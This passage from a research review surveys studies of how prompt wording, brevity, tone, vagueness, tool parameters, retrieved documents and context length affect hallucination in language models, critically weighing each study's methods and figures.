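Model judges tend to favour long answers, which could have produced this result without any change in accuracy. The researchers therefore reviewed 50 verdicts on brief answers and 50 on ordinary ones, and found three wrong verdicts in each group. The sample is small, but this bias is unlikely to explain a drop of 20%.

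The criterion for failure depended on the question. If the premise was made up, as in a question about the name of the first dog elected US president, a model failed if it answered as though the premise were true. If the question was sensible and only the satirical answer was false, a model failed only if it presented that answer as true. For example, a model asked for the second leading cause of death in the US failed if it said yoga, but passed if it gave any other wrong answer. The researchers chose satire partly because models had probably seen it in training. A model that repeats a satirical article from its training data makes a factual error, while one that invents a name for the dog produces an extrinsic hallucination. The published figures combine these two kinds of error.

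Dora's explanation is that a good rebuttal generally takes more words than a short answer allows, so the model must either give a brief falsehood or refuse unhelpfully. The experiment didn't test this, and length can't be the whole reason, because "There is no such plan" is only five words long and would have passed. Another possible explanation is that short answers in the training data are usually a name, date or number, so asking for one makes a correction less likely whatever its length. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding "or say that the premise is false" to the instruction to be brief. If that removed most of the drop, lack of room would not be the main problem.

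The models that were sensitive to tone were not especially likely to be sensitive to brevity:

| | Affected by brevity | No significant effect of brevity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected by tone | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1, Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 Max, DeepSeek V3 |
| No significant effect of tone | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

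If the two effects were unrelated, we would expect about $17 \times \frac{10}{17} \times \frac{11}{17} \approx 6.5$ models to show both, and six did. Resisting a confident user and correcting a premise in a few words therefore seem to be separate abilities. For example, none of the three Claude models showed a significant effect of tone, but all three did worse when told to be brief.

### When brevity helps

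Asking for a short answer can also make a model more accurate. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from standard benchmarks and picked out 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Seven of the models then answered these problems with and without a word limit (50 words for mathematics, 10 for reading comprehension). The limit raised the large models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5% and lowered the small models' from 84.4% to 81.3%.

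Hakim attributes the gain to large models making fewer of the errors that come from writing too much. The limit cut their typical answer from 197 tokens to 78. But the selection of problems probably exaggerates the benefit. Large models tended to get these problems wrong, so almost any change of wording would give them another chance to get some right. Testing a harmless rewording with no word limit would have shown how much of the gain came from that. Accuracy was lower when models had to give only the answer, without reasoning, than when they had the word limit. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the word limit didn't help large models catch up with small ones.

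This doesn't contradict the Phare result. Every problem in Hakim's experiment had a correct answer, so a model never needed to abstain or object to the question. A short answer leaves less room for error, which helps when the question is sound, but it may also leave out the correction when the premise is false.

### Blanks to fill

Many models can call tools, such as a program that books a flight, by filling in a list of parameters. In another part of Phare, users asked for an action but left out information the tool required. In Dora's example, a tool needs a first name, a surname and an age, but the user gives only the names. The model should ask for the age or hold off on calling the tool.

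Leaving out a parameter lowered accuracy more than adding unnecessary information or giving values that needed conversion. Models tended to make up the missing value and call the tool anyway. This is the clearest case of extrinsic hallucination in Phare, because neither the prompt nor the training data contains the user's age. Programs checked most of the calls, so this result depends less on model judges than the others do.

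The tools had no optional parameters or default values, so every parameter needed a value. Like a command, a required parameter implies that a value exists. The researchers didn't compare required parameters with optional ones, so it is unclear how much this implication contributed.

In the conversion test, a user wanted Argentinian restaurants near Kumbo, a town in Cameroon, and the tool required coordinates. The model supplied coordinates about 260 kilometres from the town. It could have learned the right ones, so this error may be a failure of recall, whereas for the missing age there was nothing to recall.

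### Commands

*Tone Matters* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to increasingly forceful requests for details that an image doesn't show. The study used 600 generated images in which the important detail was missing or illegible, such as a name badge with unreadable text or a clock without hands. Three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered five prompts about each image, giving 3,000 responses per model. People counted a response as a hallucination if it supplied a specific name, time or other detail. These hallucinations were extrinsic because neither the image nor the training data could support the detail. GPT-4o-mini rated how confident and elaborate each invention was.

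The table paraphrases the prompts for the name badge and shows where each model's hallucination rate fell.

| Level | Request | Rate fell from the previous level in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Say whether the name is clearly visible, yes or no | |
| 2 | Please attempt to transcribe the name | None (it rose sharply in all three) |
| 3 | Accurately transcribe the name | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| 4 | You are required to transcribe the name | Qwen2-VL-7B |
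| 5 | Give the name immediately, without refusing or explaining | MiniCPM-V 2.6 |

The effect did not rise steadily. The only increase shared by all three models was from level 1 to level 2, where the task changed along with the tone. At level 1 the model could hallucinate only by saying "Yes", but at level 2 it had to produce text.

That first step still shows what can happen when a request implies that an answer exists. In one example, a model correctly said that the time on a watch wasn't clearly visible when the prompt asked whether it was, but gave the time as 3:13 at every higher level, where the prompt assumed the time was visible. On another image, it declined to give a time at level 2, then read an illegible clock as 10:10 at levels 3 and 4, adding that advertisements often show clocks at this time. The request to read the clock seems to have led the model to give the most common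 time in pictures of clocks.

Hong and colleagues suggest that very forceful prompts activate the models' safety training, which makes them refuse. Some of the responses fit this explanation, but the prompts fit it less well. Even the level 5 prompts shown are bossy rather than abusive, and for two of the models the drop came earlier, at levels with no hostile wording. Each level also had only one basic wording, so a drop may reflect a particular phrase. The level 5 clock prompt asks for the "name" on the clock, apparently by mistake.

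A refusal at these levels doesn't always mean the model has recognized the problem. When ordered to read an illegible badge, one model replied that it should not disclose the name for privacy reasons. This counted as a correct response, although it wrongly implied there was a name to disclose.

Some prompts also require answers to meet a condition that the model can't easily satisfy. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) describes a test in which models had to list computer science papers from journals only, although much of the field's best-known work is published at conferences. Models without reasoning broke the rule in 66% to 75% of cases, but the conference papers they gave were real. With reasoning, models followed the rule more often but were less accurate, and both models tested made up more publications outright. A false journal reference is harder to spot than a conference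 paper on the list, because it appears to meet the user's request.

### Demands for a straight answer

Users also demand certainty. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a high school student's experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, measured how such demands affect hedging (phrases such as "perhaps" and "it depends"). Three small commercial models each answered 100 questions in three versions. One version invited caveats, one was the plain question, and one demanded a straight answer with no maybes or qualifiers. Hedging, scored from 0 to 4, averaged 1.59 with the invitation, 0.83 with the plain question and 0.21 with the demand.

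The main comparison is between a prompt that invites caveats and one that forbids them, so it mainly shows that models follow instructions. The drop from 0.83 to 0.21 is more useful because the plain question neither invited nor forbade caveats. However, each model answered each version only once, and the model judge exactly matched a human rater's score on only 67% of the responses checked.

The experiment measured style, not correctness. Models hedged almost only on matters of opinion, such as whether remote work is better than office work. On factual questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, they hardly hedged even in the plain version. The results therefore suggest that demanding certainty can remove wording that would have warned a user of a doubtful answer, but they don't show that it causes hallucination. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to say without qualifiers whether eating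 meat is ethical. It answered "No", then added that its straight answer was misleading.

There is much stronger evidence that a demand can increase wrong answers when it changes the incentive to answer, as when Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess. An insistent tone alone has a weak and unpredictable effect.

### Insults and stray words

*Toxic HallucinAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured how adding one word to the end of each question changed models' accuracy. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or insulting, from "silly" to severe profanity. The models had to answer with a single token. A later version, retitled *Prompt PerturbAItions*, covers seven models and 900 questions on science, mathematics and academic subjects. The table shows the change relative to each model's accuracy without the extra word.

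| Model | Polite word | Random word | Mild insult | Severe insult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | −2.2% | −6.9% | −2.8% | −4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.5% | −22.3% | +0.9% | −20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | −14.2% | −12.6% | −3.1% | −8.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −4.5% | −25.0% | −6.0% | −15.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | −18.6% | −35.7% | −34.8% | −36.1% |

Severe insults usually did more damage than mild ones, but random words such as "banana" did about as much as severe insults, and often more, so hostility can't be the main cause. An irrelevant word just before the answer seems to be enough to disrupt the prediction. Further tests inside three small models fit this explanation, because the feature that responded most strongly to the change was typically one for the added word itself, rude or not.

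The title overstates what the experiment shows about hallucination. The models had to answer in one token, so they could not explain any doubt, and the score counted every wrong answer, including arithmetic mistakes. Gemini lost accuracy mostly on mathematics problems, where it fell from 82% to 53% with a random word and to 50% with a severe insult, while GPT-5-nano stayed at about 95%. When models could write a full answer, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. An insult in an ordinary conversation probably has little effect on accuracy.

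### Assigned roles

Developers often begin a system prompt by giving the model a role, such as an expert in some field. This might make the model less likely to abstain, because experts in the training data mostly answer the questions people ask them. Or it might have no effect, since the role adds no knowledge.

One of Phare's neutral system prompts and one of its brief ones described the model as an expert at answering questions. This kept the role from distorting the comparison of brief and neutral prompts. But Le Jeune and colleagues didn't report results for the expert prompts separately, so these experiments can't show whether the role itself affects hallucination.

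Their tool test shows why the effect of a role should be tested separately. Half of the prompts began with a system prompt that called the model a "powerful AI Assistant", gave rules for dates and conversions, and said that the model could decline or ask if information was missing. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse with this system prompt than without it, despite the permission to ask. On a larger set of questions, some models did better with it and others worse. The role, the formatting rules or the length of the instructions could be responsible. To isolate the role, an experimenter would have to change only that sentence and include questions that the model should decline, since a role could make the model answer more questions without making it more accurate.

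### Stronger models

Stronger models don't seem reliably less sensitive to pressure. In Phare, asking for brevity had a significant effect on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, but not on the smaller GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 27B. This could be because the smaller models already accepted many false premises under neutral instructions, which would leave them less room to get worse. For tone, the model's developer seems to matter more than its size. Tone had no significant effect on any of the Claude or Llama models, but it did on both Mistral models and both OpenAI models. Dora takes the resistance of some models as a sign that training can solve the problem.

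The two smallest models in the table lost a lot of accuracy when the prompt contained stray words and insults. But Llama 3.2 1B, an even smaller model, lost none when the added word was a severe insult. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, lost more accuracy than Llama 3 8B.

The later Phare tests included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and several reasoning models. Berenstein reports that reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims that a user stated openly, but had no significant advantage on leading questions or subtle false premises. Tool use had hardly improved, except in Google's Gemini models, which started from a low level. None of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor from 18 months earlier.

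Berenstein doesn't give new figures comparing confident with unsure users or brief with neutral instructions, so it isn't known whether those gaps have narrowed. Newer models probably give in to confident users less often, since they have improved on openly stated claims. There is less reason to expect improvement under instructions to be brief, because the questions in that test usually assumed the falsehood, and reasoning models showed no advantage on such questions.

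## Vague, complicated and reworded questions

A question can leave out information the model needs to tell what the user means. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, call such a question underspecified because it has no single interpretation without more context. The question in their title comes from a widely used set of test questions. It doesn't specify the championship, the year or how to measure wealth. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, but the answer key lists Manchester City.

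A question can be vague in several ways. "What's the capital?" leaves out the country. A question about when the Giants last reached the playoffs could concern a baseball team or an American football team. "Broke out" can have a political or a military sense in a question about a war, and a request for the best smartwatches doesn't specify the criteria for judging them.

This is a different problem from missing knowledge. A question about an obscure chemist's birthday is clear, but the model hasn't learned the answer. With the Giants, the model may have learned the right date for both teams and still give the one the user didn't want. That answer has support in the training data, so it isn't an extrinsic hallucination, though a benchmark with one answer per question will count it as wrong. Another test question is who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride".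 The answer key lists Mendelssohn, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered Wagner. But these are two different pieces, and Wagner did write "Here Comes the Bride".

A vague question can also lead a model to invent facts. If a user asks which tribe "this chief" belonged to without naming the chief, the model has to guess who the chief is before it can answer, and it has no basis for the guess.

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle used a small model to identify underspecified questions among 3,824 from four benchmarks. It labeled between 16% and 53% of each set as underspecified. These shares are rough, since the model was right on only 77% of the questions an expert checked. GPT-4o and Gemini did worse on the underspecified questions. Their scores mostly improved, by up to 20 points, after another model rewrote the questions to fit the answer key. The rewriting model had access to the answers, so these gains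 are an upper limit on what clearer wording could achieve.

### Which features go with wrong answers

In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns on a much larger scale. They labeled 369,837 questions from 13 datasets, mostly with GPT-4o, for 17 features that affect how well people understand a question. For example, "Tell me about Tesla" lacks specificity because it could refer to the company, the cars or the stock.

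Models may have memorized benchmark questions, so GPT-4o wrote six paraphrases of each one and answered those instead. A question was "safe" if all six answers were right, "borderline" if one to three were wrong, and "risky" if four or more were wrong. A model judge's verdict made up 60% of each answer's score, and two measures of how closely the text matched the answer key made up the other 40%. The cutoff was 50%, so the judge's verdict always decided the outcome.

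An ordinal regression then estimated how each feature shifts a question along the scale from safe to risky. It gives the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so a feature with odds ratio $R$ changes the probability to $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = R \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Lack of specificity had an odds ratio of 2.38. If a question has a 20% chance of being risky, its odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 2.38 gives odds of 0.595, or a probability of $0.595/1.595$, which is about 37%, so the risk less than doubles.

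| Feature | Odds ratio | A risk of 20% becomes | Adjusted difference in risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of specificity | 2.38 | 37% | +21.2 points |
| Several subordinate clauses | 1.76 | 31% | +10.3 points |
| Negation | 1.36 | 25% | No estimate |
| Pronoun with no clear referent | 1.24 | 24% | +5.9 points |
| Rare words | 1.10 | 22% | +1.5 points |
| Presupposition | 1.06 | 21% | +1.6 points |
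| Answerable question | 0.33 | 8% | No estimate |

Vagueness had the strongest association with increased hallucination, followed by nested clauses, as in a question that asks which regulators, according to a leaked memo, will approve a drug first if a trial succeeds. Rare words, which often trouble human readers, made little difference. Presupposition also had a very small association, but this doesn't contradict the experiments on false premises, because GPT-4o found a presupposition in 87% of the questions and most of those presuppositions were presumably true.

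The results for question length conflict. In the regression, longer questions had a lower risk, with an odds ratio of 0.81 for the scaled measure of length. But among open-ended questions, the share of risky ones rose sharply with length. The mix of question types probably explains this. Some questions came with a passage that contained the answer, and Watson and colleagues counted the passage as part of the length. Only 8% of these long questions were risky, compared with 45% of open-ended ones, so pooling the two types makes longer questions look less risky. Questions with more clauses also had a lower risk, perhaps for the same reason, even though questions labelled as having nested clauses had a higher risk.

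These associations don't show that vague wording causes hallucination. The judge could only mark each answer correct or incorrect against a key, so the count of hallucinations includes ordinary factual errors, sensible answers to another reading of the question and, presumably, requests for clarification. If a question leaves out the year, answers to it will tend to be marked incorrect even if the model invents nothing.

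The study also tested only one model, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which wrote both the paraphrases and the answers. This matters most for rare words, because GPT-4o was told to keep the meaning but change the wording, and it may have replaced many rare words before answering.

To estimate a feature's effect from existing questions, a researcher needs similar questions with and without it. Watson and colleagues calculated how likely each question was to have a given feature, based on its other features and its dataset. For lack of specificity, 81% of questions had a probability between 5% and 95%, so there were enough comparable questions to produce the adjusted difference of about 21 points. For answerability, only 34% were in that range. About 93% of the questions were answerable, and most of the others were quite unlike them, so there is no adjusted estimate. The adjustment for lack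 of specificity covers only what the researchers measured, and vague questions might also differ in ways they didn't measure, such as concerning more obscure subjects.

### The same question without its subject

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) avoided this problem by asking each question twice, once in full and once without its subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The answer key stayed the same, so differences in difficulty between subjects can't explain the result. Five open models answered 142 of these pairs.

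| Outcome | Full question | Subject removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification, or refusal | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Wrong, among answers attempted | 39.1% | 52.0% |

The error rate among attempted answers rose by 13 points. Wrong answers fell slightly as a share of all questions, because the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer about a third of the time.

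The fairest comparison uses the 469 cases in which a model attempted both versions. Removing the subject turned a right answer into a wrong one in 97 cases and a wrong answer into a right one in 20, which raised the error rate by 16 percentage points. So the vague wording made answers less reliable, and the models avoided some errors by abstaining.

The two raters originally labeled most requests for clarification as wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues noticed this before the final analysis and reclassified 238 responses to the vague questions. Without that correction, wrong answers could have made up as much as 68% of those responses instead of 34.5%. The raters had agreed closely, so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the mistake. A model judge limited to "correct" and "incorrect" could easily inflate the apparent effect of vagueness in the same way.

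Only 5.7% of the models' attempted answers to vague questions named the subject that the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing. A hedge such as "I think" or "might" appeared in 27% of wrong answers to vague questions and 22% of wrong answers to full ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The system prompt included an instruction to answer concisely, which may have reduced both caveats and requests for clarification.

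Many of these wrong answers are closer to extrinsic hallucination than GPT-4o's answer about Leicester City was. If a question asks which tribe a chief led without naming him, neither the prompt nor the training data can support an answer. Some of the correct answers were also unsupported, although some questions still contained enough clues to identify the subject.

Vagueness seems to cause a different problem for research agents, which are programs that search for documents and write long reports with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as the time period, the technical terms and the user's preferences from research questions, then compared three agents' reports on the vague and complete versions. The reports on the vague versions covered much less of what the user originally wanted to know.

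But the citations remained about as sound as before. When all the details were missing, the share of cited documents that supported the attached claims rose by 0.5 points for one of the two agents whose citations the researchers could check and fell by 2.1 points for the other. Neither change was statistically significant. Wen and colleagues conclude that vague questions don't lead to more hallucination. This is a little too strong, since the measure only checks claims against the documents they cite and leaves out claims without citations. Still, it makes sense that an agent with a search tool would be less prone to invention here, because it can usually find documents about whichever interpretation it chooses.

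The agents rarely asked the user anything. Most often they showed no sign of noticing that information was missing, and when they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued.

### Rewording can change the answers but not the score

A clear question can also get a different answer when only its presentation changes. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) studied this in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, testing 16 open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They call the effect prompt multiplicity, in which different forms of a prompt score about equally well overall but produce different answers to individual questions.

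Suppose a model $G$ answers $n$ questions, and each question $x_k$ appears in several prompt forms $p_1, \dots, p_r$. Ambiguity is the share of questions that get at least two different answers:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_{i,j}\ \mathbf{1}\big[G(p_i(x_k)) \neq G(p_j(x_k))\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. (Despite its name, this measure describes the model's answers, and a perfectly clear question can count as ambiguous.) Self-consistency applies to a single question. It is the probability that two of its forms, picked at random, get the same answer:

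$$SC(x_k) = \Pr_{i \neq j}\big[G(p_i(x_k)) = G(p_j(x_k))\big].$$

In the following made-up example, a model answers five questions in five wordings, and the right answer is always A.

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Self-consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A | 1.0 |
| 2 | A | B | B | A | B | 0.4 |
| 3 | B | A | C | B | A | 0.2 |
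| 4 | C | C | A | C | C | 0.6 |
| 5 | D | D | D | D | D | 1.0 |

The model answers two of the five questions correctly with every wording, so its accuracy is always 40%. But its answers to three of the questions change with the wording, so ambiguity is 60%. For question 2, the five wordings form ten pairs. The answers match on A in one pair and on B in three, so self-consistency is 0.4. The model gets only question 1 right however the user words it, so the accuracy of 40% overstates what it can reliably answer.

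On a large benchmark, gains and losses cancel in the same way. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 questions are unstable, and each of these has a one-in-three chance of a right answer in any given wording, independently of the others. The number of right answers then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{6{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3}} \approx 37,$$

or 0.37 percentage points of the whole test. Accuracy hardly moves, although well over half of the individual answers can change.

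On Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions, Llama 2 13B Chat averaged 34.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.42 points, while its answers to 60.5% of the questions changed at least once. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy, 34.6%, but changed its answers to only 31.0% of the questions.

Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the Med-HALT answer options into 20 different orders but didn't reword the questions. For most of the other benchmarks, they shuffled or replaced the worked examples in the prompt. The only benchmark they reworded in the main experiments was Wiki-FACTOR, which tests facts from Wikipedia. Across ten paraphrases, the models' answers changed on 37% to 48% of the items, while the standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.8 and 1.5 points. The researchers didn't check that every paraphrase kept the original meaning, so some of the changes may have been justified.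 A single differing answer is also enough for a question to count as ambiguous, so the percentage tends to grow with the number of versions tried. The models date from 2021 to 2024 and have at most 30 billion parameters, so current ones may well be more consistent.

Stable and unstable errors probably have different causes. When asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently chose the answer that the mouse will ask for a glass of milk. That answer comes from a well-known children's book, so the model was repeating something from its training data. But when asked for the minimum number of lobes needed to form a permanent tooth, it chose one, two, three or four depending on the order of the options. This looks like guessing, and it is a better sign than a stable error that the model lacks support for its answer. It isn't proof, because a model can also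 have the right information and fail to use it in some wordings.

This means that rewording may change which questions fail without increasing how many fail. As with Hakim's test of word limits, retesting only the questions a model got wrong can make a change with no net benefit look helpful, because it leaves out the right answers that the change would spoil. A test has to count both the answers that improve and the answers that get worse. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, 97 answers got worse and 20 got better. If removing the subject had only shuffled the errors, the two numbers should have been about equal.

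### Does it help to write formally?

Rawte and colleagues (2023) carried out an early study of prompt style, *Exploring the Relationship between LLM Hallucinations and Prompt Linguistic Nuances*, which they called preliminary. They used news tweets from the *New York Times* to examine the readability, formality and concreteness of prompts. Readability depends on word complexity and sentence length, and concreteness is the use of words for specific, tangible things. *The Illusionist's Prompt* (2025) cites this study and one from 2024 for the finding that more readable, formal and concrete prompts tend to get more factual answers.

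Later work supports only part of this. The best evidence is for specificity, which is related to concreteness but not quite the same, since a question can use concrete words and still omit the year. The evidence on readability is mixed. In the study by Watson and colleagues, nested clauses were associated with more errors, but rare words made little difference. They didn't test formality. The experiments that added a polite word to each question found no consistent benefit.

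Press coverage has nevertheless treated users' writing style as a major cause of hallucination. Notebookcheck's *Study finds: Users are the real cause of AI hallucinations* (2025) advises people to write to chatbots politely and in complete, grammatical sentences. It bases this advice on *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025), which did not measure hallucination.

Zhang and Yu, who work at Amazon, compared customers' messages to human agents with customers' messages to chatbots. A model judge scored the messages to humans 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar. Scores for clarity and informativeness did not differ significantly, so these customers weren't being vaguer with chatbots.

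The researchers then trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to sort messages by what the customer wanted. The model had to choose a label from a fixed list, so it had little opportunity to invent facts, and its mistakes were wrong labels. Training on a mixture of blunt, ordinary and polite messages improved its accuracy by 2.9% in relative terms. The researchers also had another model rewrite blunt messages in the style that people use with human agents, which is close to the advice in the press, and accuracy fell by 1.9%.

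## Documents and earlier turns in the prompt

Documents and earlier exchanges can add new facts to a prompt, unlike politer wording. A document may supply exactly what a model needs to answer a question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that places the room at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, answers the question. A passage explaining that 404 errors come from mistyped addresses and deleted pages is on the same subject but doesn't help.

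A model may also miss the answer among irrelevant material in the context, or follow what it learned in training when the document contradicts it. In a long conversation, the context includes the model's own earlier answers and any mistakes in them.

### Relevant documents that lack the answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question, even if that answer is false. For example, the passage about room 404 at CERN is sufficient, although the story it tells is an urban legend. A model that repeats the story makes a factual error, even though its answer is grounded in the prompt.

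The researchers first labeled 115 difficult questions and their documents by hand. They then tested five models, and the table shows how four of them responded. They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, so the figures include ordinary factual errors.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Abstained, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
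| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

All the models abstained far more often when the documents lacked the answer, so they evidently detected the gap in many cases. Claude made very few mistakes when the documents were sufficient but answered more than a third of the questions wrongly when they were not. Only 52 questions had insufficient documents, so Gemini's 40% is 21 wrong answers and GPT-4o's 15% is eight. The researchers also used Gemini, which had agreed with the human labels 93% of the time, to label documents as sufficient or insufficient for three larger sets of questions. They report that when the documents for these questions were insufficient, models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained.

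This doesn't show that the insufficient documents caused the wrong answers, since the models might have made the same mistakes without them. But Joren and colleagues report that adding documents reduced abstention from 84.1% to 52% for Claude, 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and 100% to 18.6% for Gemini. They suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident. Some of this fall is desirable, though, because many of the documents contained the answer.

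Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the same research at Google, report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. This comparison may overstate the effect of insufficient context, because the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those with insufficient documents, which may well be harder. The comparison is fairer for Mistral 7B, a small model, because it answered the same questions with and without documents.

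| Questions | Documents | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSiQue | No | 6.6% | 63.6% | 29.8% |
| MuSiQue | Yes | 28.8% | 59.4% | 11.8% |
| HotpotQA | No | 32.0% | 60.4% | 7.6% |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 46.6% | 44.2% | 9.2% |

Documents reduced wrong answers on both datasets, even though abstention fell sharply on MuSiQue, where over half the questions had insufficient documents. Abstention could fall further in a stronger model that abstains more without documents. To isolate the effect of insufficient documents, researchers would have to test only the questions that have them, each with and without the documents.

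A model can also answer correctly from learned knowledge when the document is insufficient. One question was which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played on the television series *Married... with Children*. The document lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, which a model may have learned in training. On the larger sets, models answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context correctly. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to learned knowledge, and some to lucky guesses on questions with few possible answers.

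### Long prompts and irrelevant material

Irrelevant text can cause errors even when a prompt contains everything the model needs. Joren and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Shi and colleagues found this by adding irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems. In the experiments on insults, single stray words had a similar effect on some models.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested much longer prompts, of about 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. A program created a database of fictional entities and facts, then generated documents from it using templates. Some questions were about entities that appeared in none of the documents, or details that a particular document left out. The correct response was to abstain, and no training data could support an answer because the entities and facts were fictional. The error rate on these questions is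 therefore a fairly clean measure of extrinsic hallucination, and a program could score the answers without a model judge.

Roig, of Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 open-weight models at the shortest length, 26 at the middle one and 11 at the longest. For some of these models, the table gives the lowest rate across all temperature settings.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
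| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | Not tested |

When the context grew to 128,000 tokens, fabrication rose in 19 of the 26 models tested at both lengths and fell in seven, with a median rise of about 4 percentage points. The near tripling reported in Roig's summary is true of GLM 4.5, the best model, but isn't typical. At 200,000 tokens, the increase was larger for most models and drastic for GLM 4.6.

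The choice of model mattered more than prompt length in most cases. At 32,000 tokens, the median model invented answers to about a quarter of the questions that the documents didn't answer. A model could be good at finding facts in the documents and still invent answers often. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about facts in a single document, but invented answers to 53% of the unanswerable questions.

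The experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of irrelevant material, because the longer prompts also contained more documents about other entities. Some of the results may also be unstable. Qwen3 Next had a rate of 40.9% at 32,000 tokens in an earlier run of the same kind of test, described in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), compared with 7.0% in the later run. GLM 4.6 collapsed in both runs.

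Long prompts don't always lead models to invent facts. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that most models rarely hallucinated on its long documents under ordinary instructions, although Claude Haiku 4.5 did so occasionally. It also notes that a model that refuses every question would get a perfect score on this measure. Roig's separate score for finding facts helps rule out refusals as the explanation for a low hallucination rate.

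### Worked examples

Developers often include worked examples in a prompt. These examples mainly convey the task and the answer format, and changing or reordering them can change a model's answers to individual questions.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested whether truthful examples in the prompt make a censored Chinese model, Qwen3 32B, more honest. The researchers had the model answer the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, used a model judge to discard untruthful or incorrect answers, and drew examples at random from the remaining 533. Honesty rose well above the baseline but began to fall at 32 examples, so the researchers used 16 in their main tests. They found that the benefit came mainly from filling the context, and much less from the content of the examples. The test measured whether the model would disclose what it knew, so it isn't direct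 evidence about hallucination.

Examples could also make a model more likely to invent an answer if they all contain answers, because the pattern suggests that the next question has one too. Joren and colleagues found something similar when they trained Mistral 7B further on 2,000 questions that all had answers, after which it stopped abstaining altogether. When they replaced a fifth of the answers with "I don't know", it still abstained on only about 1% to 2% of questions. A few examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, so their effect may be weaker.

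### When a document contradicts learned knowledge

A model can be given a clear and complete document and still not follow it. Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested this by asking ten models to turn descriptions of business processes into formal diagrams. The models had probably learned how such processes usually work. A sales order, for example, normally starts with a customer inquiry and ends with a confirmation.

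The researchers took four ordinary processes and made two altered versions of each, one with the steps reversed and one with the step names shuffled. The reversed sales order process may begin with the company sending a confirmation and end with the customer's inquiry. Each model drew diagrams of the processes from written descriptions and, separately, from event logs, which list the steps in the order they occurred. A program then checked whether each diagram was closest to the ordinary, reversed or shuffled process.

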